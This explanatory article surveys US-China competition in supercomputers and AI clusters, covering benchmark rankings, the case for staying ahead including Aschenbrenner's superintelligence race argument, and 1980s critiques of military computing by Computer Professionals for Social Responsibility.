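# Competition between great powers in supercomputing and AI, and whether racing leads to worse uses

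## Supercomputers, AI clusters and what counts as a race

A supercomputer is one of the fastest computers of its time, used mainly for large scientific and engineering simulations. States have competed for decades to own the fastest one. Supercomputers are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. Hardware that forecasts the weather can also model a nuclear warhead. In the 2020s the competition has expanded to include AI clusters, which are large sets of linked chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Politicians and commentators often describe this competition as a race, chiefly between the United States and China. They disagree about whether a country has to win it and whether racing leads people to put computers to worse uses.

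### Measuring speed

A simulation divides part of the world into small cells, uses the laws of physics to calculate how each cell changes over a short interval, then repeats the calculation for the next interval. Smaller cells and shorter intervals make the result more accurate but require more arithmetic. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes a model of atmosphere, ocean, land and ice that runs on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine, with cells about a kilometre wide. The model simulates roughly one year per day of computing.

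Computing speed is usually measured in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, where an operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. A petaflop/s is 10^15 such operations per second and an exaflop/s is 10^18. A speed in FLOPS means little unless the precision is also given. In double precision (FP64), each number takes up 64 bits and is accurate to about 16 significant digits. Numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits need less memory and smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second, but with larger rounding errors. "Exascale" means at least one exaflop/s in double precision.

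The TOP500, a ranking that has appeared every June and November since 1993, orders machines by a benchmark called High-Performance Linpack (HPL). Owners run the test themselves and choose whether to submit the result. Linpack times the solution of n linear equations in n unknowns. The program factorises the matrix of coefficients into a lower-triangular and an upper-triangular matrix (LU factorisation), after which the unknowns follow one at a time by substitution. For large n this takes about (2/3)n³ operations, so

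speed ≈ (2/3)n³ ÷ running time.

For LineShine's record run, Dongarra gives n as 37,647,359, and Glenn K. Lockwood, who keeps detailed technical notes on supercomputers, gives the running time as 16,181 seconds, about four and a half hours. Two-thirds of n³ is 3.557 × 10^22 operations, and dividing by the time gives 2.198 × 10^18 per second, or 2.198 exaflop/s. At eight bytes per number, the matrix alone fills about 11 of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory.

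Linpack scores overstate how fast a computer will run many scientific simulations. Linpack uses a dense matrix, so the processor can reuse each number many times after fetching it from memory and seldom has to wait for data. Many simulations instead produce sparse systems, in which nearly all the coefficients are zero and each fetched number is used in only a few operations. Their speed therefore depends mainly on the memory and network. Heroux and Dongarra called Linpack "increasingly unreliable" as a guide to performance on a growing number of scientific applications, and proposed the High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) test to complement it. HPCG solves a sparse system by repeated approximation, and its designers hoped it would give manufacturers a reason to improve the parts of a machine that Linpack hardly exercises. Computers score much lower on HPCG. LineShine reaches 22.00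 petaflop/s, one per cent of its Linpack speed. The rankings also differ, with Japan's Fugaku ninth on Linpack but third on HPCG.

Another benchmark, HPL-MxP, mixes levels of numerical precision. Its organisers observe that physical models mostly need 64-bit accuracy, whereas 32 bits or fewer are enough for machine learning. The computer factorises a dense matrix in low precision, which is fast but somewhat inaccurate, then corrects the answer iteratively until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution.

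### The five exascale machines

TOP500 (2026) published its 68th list on 16 November 2026. The top ten machines are the same as in June, and five of them are exascale. The HPCG and HPL-MxP figures below are the June results in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

| Rank | Machine | Site | Country | Linpack (exaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
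| 1 | LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen | China | 2.198 | 22.00 | 7.92 | 42.2 |
| 2 | El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | United States | 1.809 | 17.41 | 16.7 | 29.7 |
| 3 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | United States | 1.353 | 14.05 | 11.4 | 24.6 |
| 4 | Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory | United States | 1.012 | 5.61 | 11.6 | 38.7 |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | Germany | 1.000 | no result | 7.92 | 15.8 |

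Which country has the fastest computer depends on the benchmark. China's LineShine is about 22 per cent faster than the US machine El Capitan on Linpack and 26 per cent faster on HPCG, though it draws 42 per cent more power. On HPL-MxP, El Capitan is more than twice as fast as LineShine. LineShine came fourth on that benchmark, less than a thousandth of an exaflop/s ahead of JUPITER, which is less than half as fast on Linpack. El Capitan's main job is stockpile stewardship, the upkeep of US nuclear warheads by simulation and experiment instead of explosive tests.

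The difference in chips explains this. The American and German machines do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, processors that do many simple calculations in parallel and run far faster in low precision than in double precision. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). LineShine has only general-purpose processors (CPUs), and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) links this design to the machine's modest gain from mixed precision. LineShine's mixed-precision speed is 3.6 times its Linpack speed, compared with more than nine times for El Capitan.

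LineShine does have hardware for AI. Dongarra reports a matrix unit in every core of its processor. But the processor's peak is 241.2 teraflop/s (trillions of operations per second) with 16-bit numbers and 60.3 with 64-bit numbers, so using 16-bit numbers can speed up raw arithmetic by at most a factor of four, and 3.6 is close to that limit. The designers chose this. Lu Yutong, who led the project, argues in Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) that matrix units inside the CPU remove the delay of moving data between CPU and GPU.

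HPL-MxP is also an imperfect measure of fitness for AI. Glenn K. Lockwood's *HPL MxP* points out that a team could roughly double its score by factorising in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, while solving the same problem to the same accuracy. The organisers ruled out arithmetic below 16 bits after 8-bit submissions began to appear around November 2025, but no version of the test involves training a model.

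The ranking also omits machines whose owners do not submit results. The Next Platform (2025) noted that China's national laboratories do not submit, and neither does the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a study of how steel ages inside nuclear reactors, used two Chinese machines that are absent from the top ten: Tianhe-3, with a theoretical peak of 1.6 exaflop/s, and New Sunway, with 1.5. El Capitan's Linpack score is 64 per cent of its theoretical peak, and LineShine's is 80 per cent. At those rates, the two Chinese machines would score between 0.96 and 1.3 exaflop/s. The world therefore quite possibly has seven or more exascale machines, including the five on the list.

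### AI clusters

An AI cluster looks like a supercomputer, with rows of cabinets, fast links and a great deal of cooling, but their chips have become less alike. Training a model consists largely of multiplying matrices. Low precision is enough for this, so manufacturers have given more and more of each chip to 16-bit, 8-bit and even 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's B200 offers up to 74 teraflop/s in double precision (64-bit). Its B300, which has more memory and is aimed at AI, offers about 1.2, according to *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026), a study of computing for telescope optics whose calculations need 64-bit arithmetic.

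Researchers disagree about how much this hurts science. Software can emulate double precision by splitting each 64-bit number into several short pieces, multiplying the pieces on the low-precision units and adding up the products. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) reports that Nvidia has adopted this technique, known as Ozaki emulation, as its official route to 64-bit matrix performance, and argues that dedicated double-precision hardware matters less than scientists think. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026) concludes from measurements of 47 configurations of eleven scientific applications and benchmarks that emulation helps with some matrix work, but that other codes still need substantial native double precision. If that is right, climate modellers cannot count on a borrowed AI cluster to perform as well as a supercomputer.

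Governments and universities own most of the leading supercomputers and divide time on them among research projects. Companies own the largest AI clusters, which they use to experiment on models, train them and answer customers' requests. Five large American cloud and internet companies held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to a TOP500 figure quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

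Few of these clusters enter the TOP500, probably partly because their chips are slow at double-precision arithmetic. A hundred thousand B300s would have a native double-precision peak of 0.12 exaflop/s, too little for the top ten even if Linpack ran at full efficiency. A company would have to take an expensive cluster away from paying work, tune it for an unfamiliar task, and then publish a result that made it look slow. One exception is Microsoft's Eagle, which uses an older Nvidia chip with better double-precision performance and ranks seventh.

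Only estimates are available for the size of AI clusters. The research organisation Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts neighbouring AI buildings (as a rule of thumb, within 10 km) as one data centre if they share an owner or operator. In its latest figures, the largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models. It has 1,246 megawatts of power capacity for computing, about eight times what the five exascale machines draw together. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, is second with 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third with 824. The 99 data centres in the dataset total 15.7 gigawatts.

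Epoch AI measures computing capacity in multiples of Nvidia's H100 chip, and puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. It bases these on peak speed at 8-bit precision, which is 1,979 teraflop/s per H100, so the site's nominal total is about 2,900 exaflop/s. That figure isn't comparable with LineShine's 2.198 exaflop/s, because it is a theoretical 8-bit peak and LineShine's is a measured 64-bit speed. A fairer comparison uses LineShine's 8-bit peak, which Dongarra gives as about 40 exa-operations per second. Colossus 2 is about seventy times larger by that measure, though the comparison is still inexact because LineShine's figure is for whole-number operations.

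The estimates are rough and quickly go out of date. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that four out of five of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and it ranked New Carlisle first as recently as 6 November. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, but its coverage is far from complete, and smaller sites are harder to find. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in China, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026.

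The November 2026 TOP500 list looks stagnant by comparison. Only 27 of its 500 systems were new, the fewest in the list's history; The Next Platform had counted 45 a year earlier. Combined Linpack performance rose by 4.4 per cent in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The AI capacity that the world adds each quarter, meanwhile, has been growing 2.5-fold a year. According to ITPro, TOP500 says that technical progress has not slowed, but that the big AI buyers have made memory and other components hard for anyone else to get.

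The record low is good evidence that the TOP500 covers a shrinking share of the world's computing, and that a country's place on it is a poorer guide to its computing strength than it was ten years ago. It is weaker evidence that AI has taken machines away from science. Part of the drop may come from owners who build systems but do not submit them to the list, and TOP500 also describes a lull before the next generation of large systems is ready. One edition of the list is not enough to separate these causes.

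### Races and worse uses

In its loosest sense, a race is any contest to get somewhere before others or to stay ahead of them. Here, a "speed race" means competition to be first to have the fastest machine or the most capable AI, as distinct from competition over how it is used. For example, two countries can compete for first place in the TOP500 supercomputer ranking while both use their machines to model ocean currents.

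An arms race is a build-up of military power by rivals, each responding to the other. Two states' military spending may rise together without either reacting to the other, for example because each state's contractors lobby well. Establishing an arms race therefore requires evidence that one side changed its plans because of the other's. This is hard to establish for LineShine. Dongarra dates the start of its hardware development to 2023, a year after the American machine Frontier became the first exascale system on the list, which looks like a response. But China had planned an exascale computer for 2020, well before Frontier existed.

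A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe and prompt them to respond, even if none of them wants a war. Suppose a government fears a rival's military AI and imposes export controls on advanced chips. The rival sees this as an attempt to keep it weak and invests heavily in making its own, which the first government takes as confirmation of its fears. Arms races can result from such a spiral, but they can also result from ambition, in which case reassurance would do little good. Computing is prone to this dilemma because its hardware has both civilian and military uses. An analyst can estimate a data centre's power from a satellite image of its cooling equipment, but cannot tell from the image whether the chips are being used to design drugs or missiles.

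"Worse uses" needs similar care, because it covers three effects that can occur separately.

- Competition may lead people to more harmful purposes. A government might move a machine from climate forecasts to the design of new weapons because its rival has done so.
- It may lead to less care in pursuing a given purpose. A company might cut short the safety tests of a medical AI system in order to release it before a competitor does.
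- It may crowd out beneficial work. A university might have to put off a supercomputer for earthquake research because AI companies have bought up the memory chips.

A developer can test a weapon carefully or rush a medical system, so harmful purpose and lack of care are separate problems. Evidence that racing causes one therefore does little to show that it causes the other, and writers on the subject often conflate them.

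There are four main positions in this debate. Advocates of staying ahead argue that a rival with faster machines or more capable AI could turn that lead into military and economic power, and that a country cannot safely leave this to chance. Critics of military funding argue that whoever pays for computing shapes how it is used, so defence money leads to harmful uses. Opponents of racing for speed say it wastes money and makes the work less safe, whatever the machine is for. Sceptics say the United States and China are not really in a race, at least as it is usually described, because they are not competing for the same thing.

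## The case for staying ahead

American officials were arguing that their country must stay ahead in supercomputing long before companies built large AI clusters, and much of their argument has carried over to AI. Pieced together from its main advocates, it has five premises:

1. Computing power improves weapons and intelligence work.
2. A rival will build faster computers and more capable AI anyway.
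3. A lead, once lost, is costly to regain.
4. A lead deters war.
5. A lead gives its holder time to be careful.

Few advocates rely on all five arguments. Officials responsible for nuclear weapons mostly cited weapons, rivals and cost. The claim that a lead gives the leader time to be careful comes from writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

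### Simulating nuclear weapons

The link between computing and weapons is clearest for nuclear warheads. *Dona Crawford addresses China's rise as supercomputing power* (Johnston, 2011) reproduces a talk in which Crawford, who headed computing at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, explained this link. She spoke in San Francisco in February 2011, three months after a Chinese machine first topped the TOP500. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon underground since 1992 or added new warhead designs, so its existing warheads were ageing. Each has thousands of parts. Plastics can give off damaging gases, metals can corrode, and radiation can change materials unpredictably. The simulations used in stockpile stewardship help engineers judge whether a warhead would still work. In the early 1990s, the weapons laboratories estimated that simulating a complete weapon within a month would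 require 100 teraflop/s, when no computer could reach even 1 teraflop/s. Crawford also credited simulation with giving the United States the confidence to dismantle warheads faster and to sign the New START arms treaty with Russia.

Crawford's account supports having a fast enough computer more than having the fastest. American warheads corrode at the same rate whatever computers China has, and Crawford said that Livermore's goal was to do the calculations it needed, not to be first. To show that a country needs a lead, advocates have to compare its weapons with a rival's or show that falling behind would make it dependent on foreign suppliers. Officials made both arguments in 2016.

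### The 2016 meeting

In June 2016 China's TaihuLight supercomputer, which used Chinese-made processors, reached 93 petaflop/s on the Linpack benchmark, nearly triple the previous record. In response, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, held a two-day meeting in Maryland that September. Their report, *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016), gives the meeting's conclusions.

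About 60 people took part. Forty came from government, including senior leaders from the two agencies and experts from seven national laboratories, ten from industry, and ten from universities and other organisations. They concluded that supercomputing is vital to designing, developing or analysing "perhaps almost all" modern weapons and security systems. Their examples were nuclear weapons, cyber operations, ships, aircraft, encryption, missile defence, precision strike and hypersonic weapons.

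The participants described several ways in which falling behind could hurt.

- Engineers use extra computing power to make simulations more faithful, so losing access to the best machines could delay a new generation of fighters, missiles or submarines.
- If China used better computers to design a new weapon, American analysts might over- or underestimate it, and the government might then spend its defence money on the wrong things.
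- American agencies might have to buy from suppliers they did not trust, or pay for a supply chain of their own.

The participants compared the last of these to shipbuilding. Commercial shipbuilding had moved abroad, so the US Navy had to support suppliers who could no longer spread their costs over civilian orders. A chip factory that served only the government would have the same problem. The comparison is good evidence that losing an industry is expensive, but weaker evidence about losing first place because, as the participants acknowledged, commercial shipbuilding left mainly for economic reasons, not because American builders had fallen behind technically.

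Participants thought leadership was extremely likely to shift if nothing was done, and many suggested that China could be ahead as early as 2020. (Japan's Fugaku took first place in June 2020.) They asked for a surge in government investment lasting about ten years, after which spending could return closer to historical levels. They proposed ten years because research takes a decade or more to affect the machines people can buy, and because China's cost advantage was shrinking. Industry representatives expected research costs in the two countries to be nearly equal within five to ten years, after which American inventiveness might count for more. The report gives no dollar figure for the surge, and participants said they could not quantify the likelihood of the harms they described.

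Many of those present, or their employers, stood to gain from the surge. The agencies bought, ran or funded supercomputers, and the industry group included companies that sold them. The organisers told participants that senior officials would use the report to set priorities and resources. The White House had already requested $318 million for 2017 for the National Strategic Computing Initiative, under which the defence and energy departments were responsible for exascale computing, according to NITRD's *SC16 Panel NSCI update*. The required reading included a think-tank report. insideHPC's *US At Risk of Falling Behind in Supercomputing* (2016) summarised that report as urging policymakers to take decisive steps to keep the country in front.

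The agencies' self-interest makes outside opinions more useful, though it doesn't make their forecast wrong, and few outsiders know how far a weapons design depends on computing. In *The DOE and NSA Construct Doomsday Scenario for American HPC*, Feldman (2017) thought the danger was exaggerated. He wrote that TaihuLight had too little memory for many applications and that three American machines under construction would overtake it within 9 to 18 months. He found it far-fetched that China could make the whole American industry obsolete in ten years. He suggested that the alarm might be a tactic to attract government money, but said it might also be legitimate analysis.

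### China's case for self-reliance

Chinese plans give good support to the premise that a rival will build the machines anyway. According to a Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher cited by Crawford, China had budgeted $2 billion for its next five-year plan and planned to use its own technology in its exascale machines for 2020. In March 2011 Hu Weiwu, chief designer of the Godson processor, told the National People's Congress that Chinese chips would need another decade to meet domestic demand. He hoped that after two decades China would sell processors to Americans the way it sold them clothes and shoes. ODNI (2012), an assessment by US intelligence analysts and computing specialists, quotes his remarks.

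Chinese official documents justify this effort largely by the danger of depending on others. The five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 made home-grown supercomputing a strategic goal. Xi Jinping told Chinese scientists in May 2018 that a country cannot get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. The plan adopted in 2021 made technological self-reliance a strategic support for national development, and in October 2025 the Communist Party's proposals for the next plan called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software.

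In 2016 participants in the NSA–DOE meeting asked what would happen to American defence if another country could dictate when the United States fielded a new capability. Chinese planners had reason to ask the same about their own country. In 2015 the US Commerce Department had restricted sales of American processors to several Chinese supercomputing centres, on the ground that their machines were believed to be involved in work on nuclear explosives. Such worries on both sides could create a security dilemma, though some of the Americans at the meeting doubted that China's motives were mainly military. Those who had dealt with Chinese researchers said their hosts saw computing mainly as a way to develop the country and lift people out of poverty. But participants noted that a country's codes for jet engines and reactors are a good guide to its ability to design weapons.

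Self-reliance is a more modest aim than leadership, because two countries can both make their own chips but only one can be ahead. Feldman expected both countries to sustain their own supercomputing industries, and thought neither could stop the other from doing so. China's ambitions sometimes go beyond self-reliance. In its 2017 plan for AI, the State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

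### From supercomputers to AI

The argument took its most explicit form in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a 12-member body that advises Congress, made racing for AI the first of its 32 recommendations. Its *2024 Report to Congress* calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program", after the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks, but the Commission's definition adds that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence.

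The Commission proposed that Congress fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the US system for defence orders. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before others, so other customers would bear any shortage of chips or electrical equipment. The proposal could therefore crowd out beneficial work even if nobody built a weapon with the AI.

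All twelve commissioners voted for the report. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report's judgement that the United States and China were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. The forum thread *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes* quotes one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who told Reuters that countries first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the US military.

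Slowing the rival is another way to keep a lead, but advocates of staying ahead do not all agree on how to do it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal to bring several agencies together in a single body, in response to China's evasion of export controls and sanctions. Participants in the 2016 meeting, however, complained that export controls on supercomputer parts hurt American companies and did little to hold back foreign ones.

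The Trump administration adopted the language of racing in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*. The plan assumes that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It proposes lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and power supplies, exports of American AI to allies, and tighter controls on chip technology. It also calls for research on making AI easier to understand and control, and for government assessment of the security risks of advanced models. On paper, at least, the administration treated work on safety as compatible with winning the race.

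The Department of Energy now leads the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the project as "building the world's most powerful scientific platform". At the SC26 supercomputing conference, the mission's director, Darío Gil, said that the United States spends $1 trillion a year on research and development and that Genesis aims to double the productivity of that money within a decade, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. He wants to combine supercomputers, AI and quantum computers and open them to scientists across the country.

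By late November 2026 about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had pledged another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing time and access to models. But FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, and Congress had not yet passed a final budget. Gil said a lack of money was limiting the programme. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he also disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it.

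People have compared both Genesis and the programme that the Commission asked for with the Manhattan Project, but Genesis is a different programme. It aims at scientific output, and much of the work is civilian. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* lists a digital model of a fusion device, a search for ways to extract rare-earth elements, and an automated assistant for tuning an isotope separator. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) presents such work as "Super Intelligence", but an assistant that tunes laboratory equipment is not superintelligence in the usual sense. According to the Department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), national security is among the aims of the wider portfolio of 297 projects. Still,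 the awards show that an appeal to national leadership can raise money for peaceful science.

### Superintelligence and deterrence

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in detail that a lead in AI would matter more than a lead in other technologies. He later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University, so he has a financial stake in how important AI becomes.

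Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He expects superintelligent systems to do the work of billions of scientists and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, about the gap between the two sides in the Gulf.

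The calculation depends on that speed-up. Sceptics cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) point out that designs still have to pass through procurement and production. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would also build the factories. If they did not, a two-year lead in AI might produce impressive designs but few finished weapons.

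Leopold Aschenbrenner expects China to compete seriously once its leaders see what is at stake. In 2024 he estimated that Huawei's AI chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar, and noted that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

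The premise that a lead deters war covers two different situations. The participants in the 2016 meeting feared that falling behind would weaken America's nuclear deterrent. Keeping warheads reliable helps to deter an attack without threatening the rival's ability to retaliate. Aschenbrenner imagines a lead large enough to remove that ability, with better sensors to find submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and defences to intercept whatever remained. A country that saw this coming would have a reason to strike while it still could. Aschenbrenner accepts that the incentives for first strikes would initially be "tremendous". He would offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

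The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power. If he is right, a disarming strike is less likely to succeed, but Rendall and colleagues note that fear of one could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis. The deterrence premise is therefore more convincing for a modest lead that leaves both sides able to retaliate than for the overwhelming lead Aschenbrenner has in mind.

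### Whether a lead would last

A lead is worth little if a rival can copy it. In 2012 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence noted how easily any country or company could assemble a supercomputer from commercial parts and open-source software. In AI the easiest things to copy are ideas and finished models. Aschenbrenner thinks American companies' better algorithms could soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he says someone could explain the essentials in a one-hour call, and the companies' security is so poor that China could steal them. A spy could also steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that a rival wouldn't need to train its own. Aschenbrenner thinks China would have the practical skill to use stolen methods, because Chinese companies already train large models.

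Aschenbrenner's reply is to make AI companies far more secure, build the big clusters in the United States and restrict chip exports. Hardware does make a lead somewhat more durable, since a thief cannot copy a data centre. But these measures work only if governments and companies carry them out. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that commercial deals and looser export controls have diverged from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

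Without good security, racing could leave the United States worse off than a slower pace would, because a rival would get the results of research that American companies paid for. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could steal an AI system able to do AI research, take fewer precautions with it, and reach superintelligence first.

### Whether a lead buys care

Aschenbrenner's most appealing argument is that a lead gives a country time to be cautious. Developers may need to stop at a critical moment to check that they can control a new system, or move much of their computing power to alignment, the work of making AI reliably do what people intend. He gives the example of a six-month delay, which would leave a country that was two years ahead with an 18-month lead but put one that was two months ahead four months behind. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University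 Press, likewise argues that the "Free World" must win the race to AGI and also avert the existential risks that any winner would still face.

The objection is that the leader may use the time to go faster. Aschenbrenner says a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improves rapidly. A leader who believes this will find it hard to give up six months, especially without knowing how far behind the rival is. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles, so a government could be two years ahead and plan as if it had two months. Several companies may also share the country's lead. If two American companies are weeks apart, neither can pause for six months without losing ground to the other, however far behind China is. Official priorities can also discourage a pause. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats moving too slowly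 as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

Aschenbrenner answers that the alternatives are worse. He expects a treaty to fail, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it, and he thinks two evenly matched countries would both abandon caution. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a country can simply leave the race, but it shows only that a lead makes a pause possible. Someone with authority over all the leading developers would still have to order the pause when the fear that justified the race was greatest.

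He also argues that the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to establish the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The dates fit his account poorly. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and its 1946 proposal for international control failed. American and Soviet negotiators drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and it opened for signature in 1968, nearly two decades after the first Soviet test.

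## The case that military money turns computing toward harm

While American officials argued for faster computers, some computer scientists objected that the military paid for too much of their field. They argued that whoever funds research chooses its problems, and that a military funder's problems are killing, spying and command. In their view, a capability built for a purpose tends to end up serving it, and a race raises the military's share of the money and silences those who object.

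### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

In 1981 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center started a mailing list about nuclear war. It grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Its co-founder Severo Ornstein had worked on SAGE, a computerised American air-defence system. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes a debate inside the group over whether to oppose military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, preferred technical arguments, and these dominated CPSR's early public statements.

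The group targeted two programmes. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. The same year the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched Strategic Computing to develop AI and the hardware to run it. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) lists three initial applications: an autonomous vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help command an aircraft-carrier group. DARPA also imagined vehicles that could carry out attack missions on their own. It expected defence against nuclear missiles to require "almost complete reliance" on automation, because the systems would have to react very quickly.

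In 1984, Ornstein, Smith and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at PARC, assessed Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Finn and DuPont quote passages in which the three warned that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", and therefore opposed letting such systems make decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

DARPA's own plan includes an example of the problem. Engineers had designed a radar to track aircraft automatically. In a recent conflict, enemy pilots who had the same radar approached in groups of four and then split in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four. Programmers at home needed several days to fix it. DARPA concluded that the military needed more adaptable computers. But as Ornstein, Smith and Suchman argued, a more adaptable computer would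 also meet situations that its designers had not foreseen.

The same weakness made them fear automated command of nuclear weapons. A government that expects an attack to destroy its missiles has a reason to launch them before the enemy's warheads land, which leaves little time to check a warning. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'* describes a system that would leave the launch decision to machines, although the version most often considered still gave the president a yes-or-no choice. That choice would still depend on what the computers showed. Scientific American (1984) listed mistaken warnings among the common worries about a policy of launching under attack.

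Military computers have given false warnings of attack. Alan Borning writes in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that on 3 June 1980 a display at the US bomber and missile command near Omaha wrongly showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Augarten reports in *Can Computers Be Fail-Safe?* (*PC Magazine*, 1986) that in 1979 an operator mistakenly loaded a tape of a simulated Soviet attack into the North American air-defence computers. People caught both errors in time, which is a reason to keep people in the process.

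Another critique, *There will always be another moonrise*, takes its title from an incident in which radars apparently picked up echoes from the moon. It argues that nobody can build an infallible automated system for launch decisions. Human commanders are not infallible either, but nobody can undo a mistaken launch, and engineers cannot test a missile defence against a real nuclear attack beforehand.

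In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jon Jacky looks back on articles he wrote between 1985 and 1987. He first presented the argument about unreliable software to a general audience in *The Atlantic*. He then wrote a book chapter on Strategic Computing that examined its sponsor, DARPA, which had played a central part in launching American computer science. Jacky described the tensions that arose when this "formerly benevolent sponsor of generic research" became, in his view, militant and politicised. He also criticised computer scientists who made excuses for the programme.

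Jacky's history complicates the argument about funding. If DARPA once paid for general research without pushing it toward weapons, the terms of a grant matter more than whether it comes from a military agency. CPSR's technical case is limited in another way, because it is mainly about reliability and so has more to do with how carefully systems are built than with what they are for. A perfectly reliable computer for launching missiles would satisfy the technical objection, but not members who thought the work was wrong.

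### Who chooses the problems

DARPA intended its military applications to direct the research. It called this "pull". A driverless vehicle, for example, would need machine vision, so researchers would have to develop it. According to the Good Science Project, planners set many of the programme's technical targets with the three applications in mind. One target was a computer that could understand speech in real time, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy place.

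But researchers also influenced the choice of applications. The planners picked ones that suited the capabilities they already expected from the research and would interest the armed services. Finn and DuPont write that DARPA's managers included the applications to satisfy generals and justify the programme to Congress. DARPA planned to spend about 16 per cent of the first three years' budget on the applications and 54 per cent on general technology. The office speech target would have suited a civilian product just as well.

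Money and hard problems can attract researchers to military work without anyone giving orders. David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a Star Wars advisory panel in 1985, wrote that he could see the dollar figures "dazzling everyone" at its first meetings. He thought the project's goals were unattainable, but wrote that some speakers could not hide their delight at the technical challenges.

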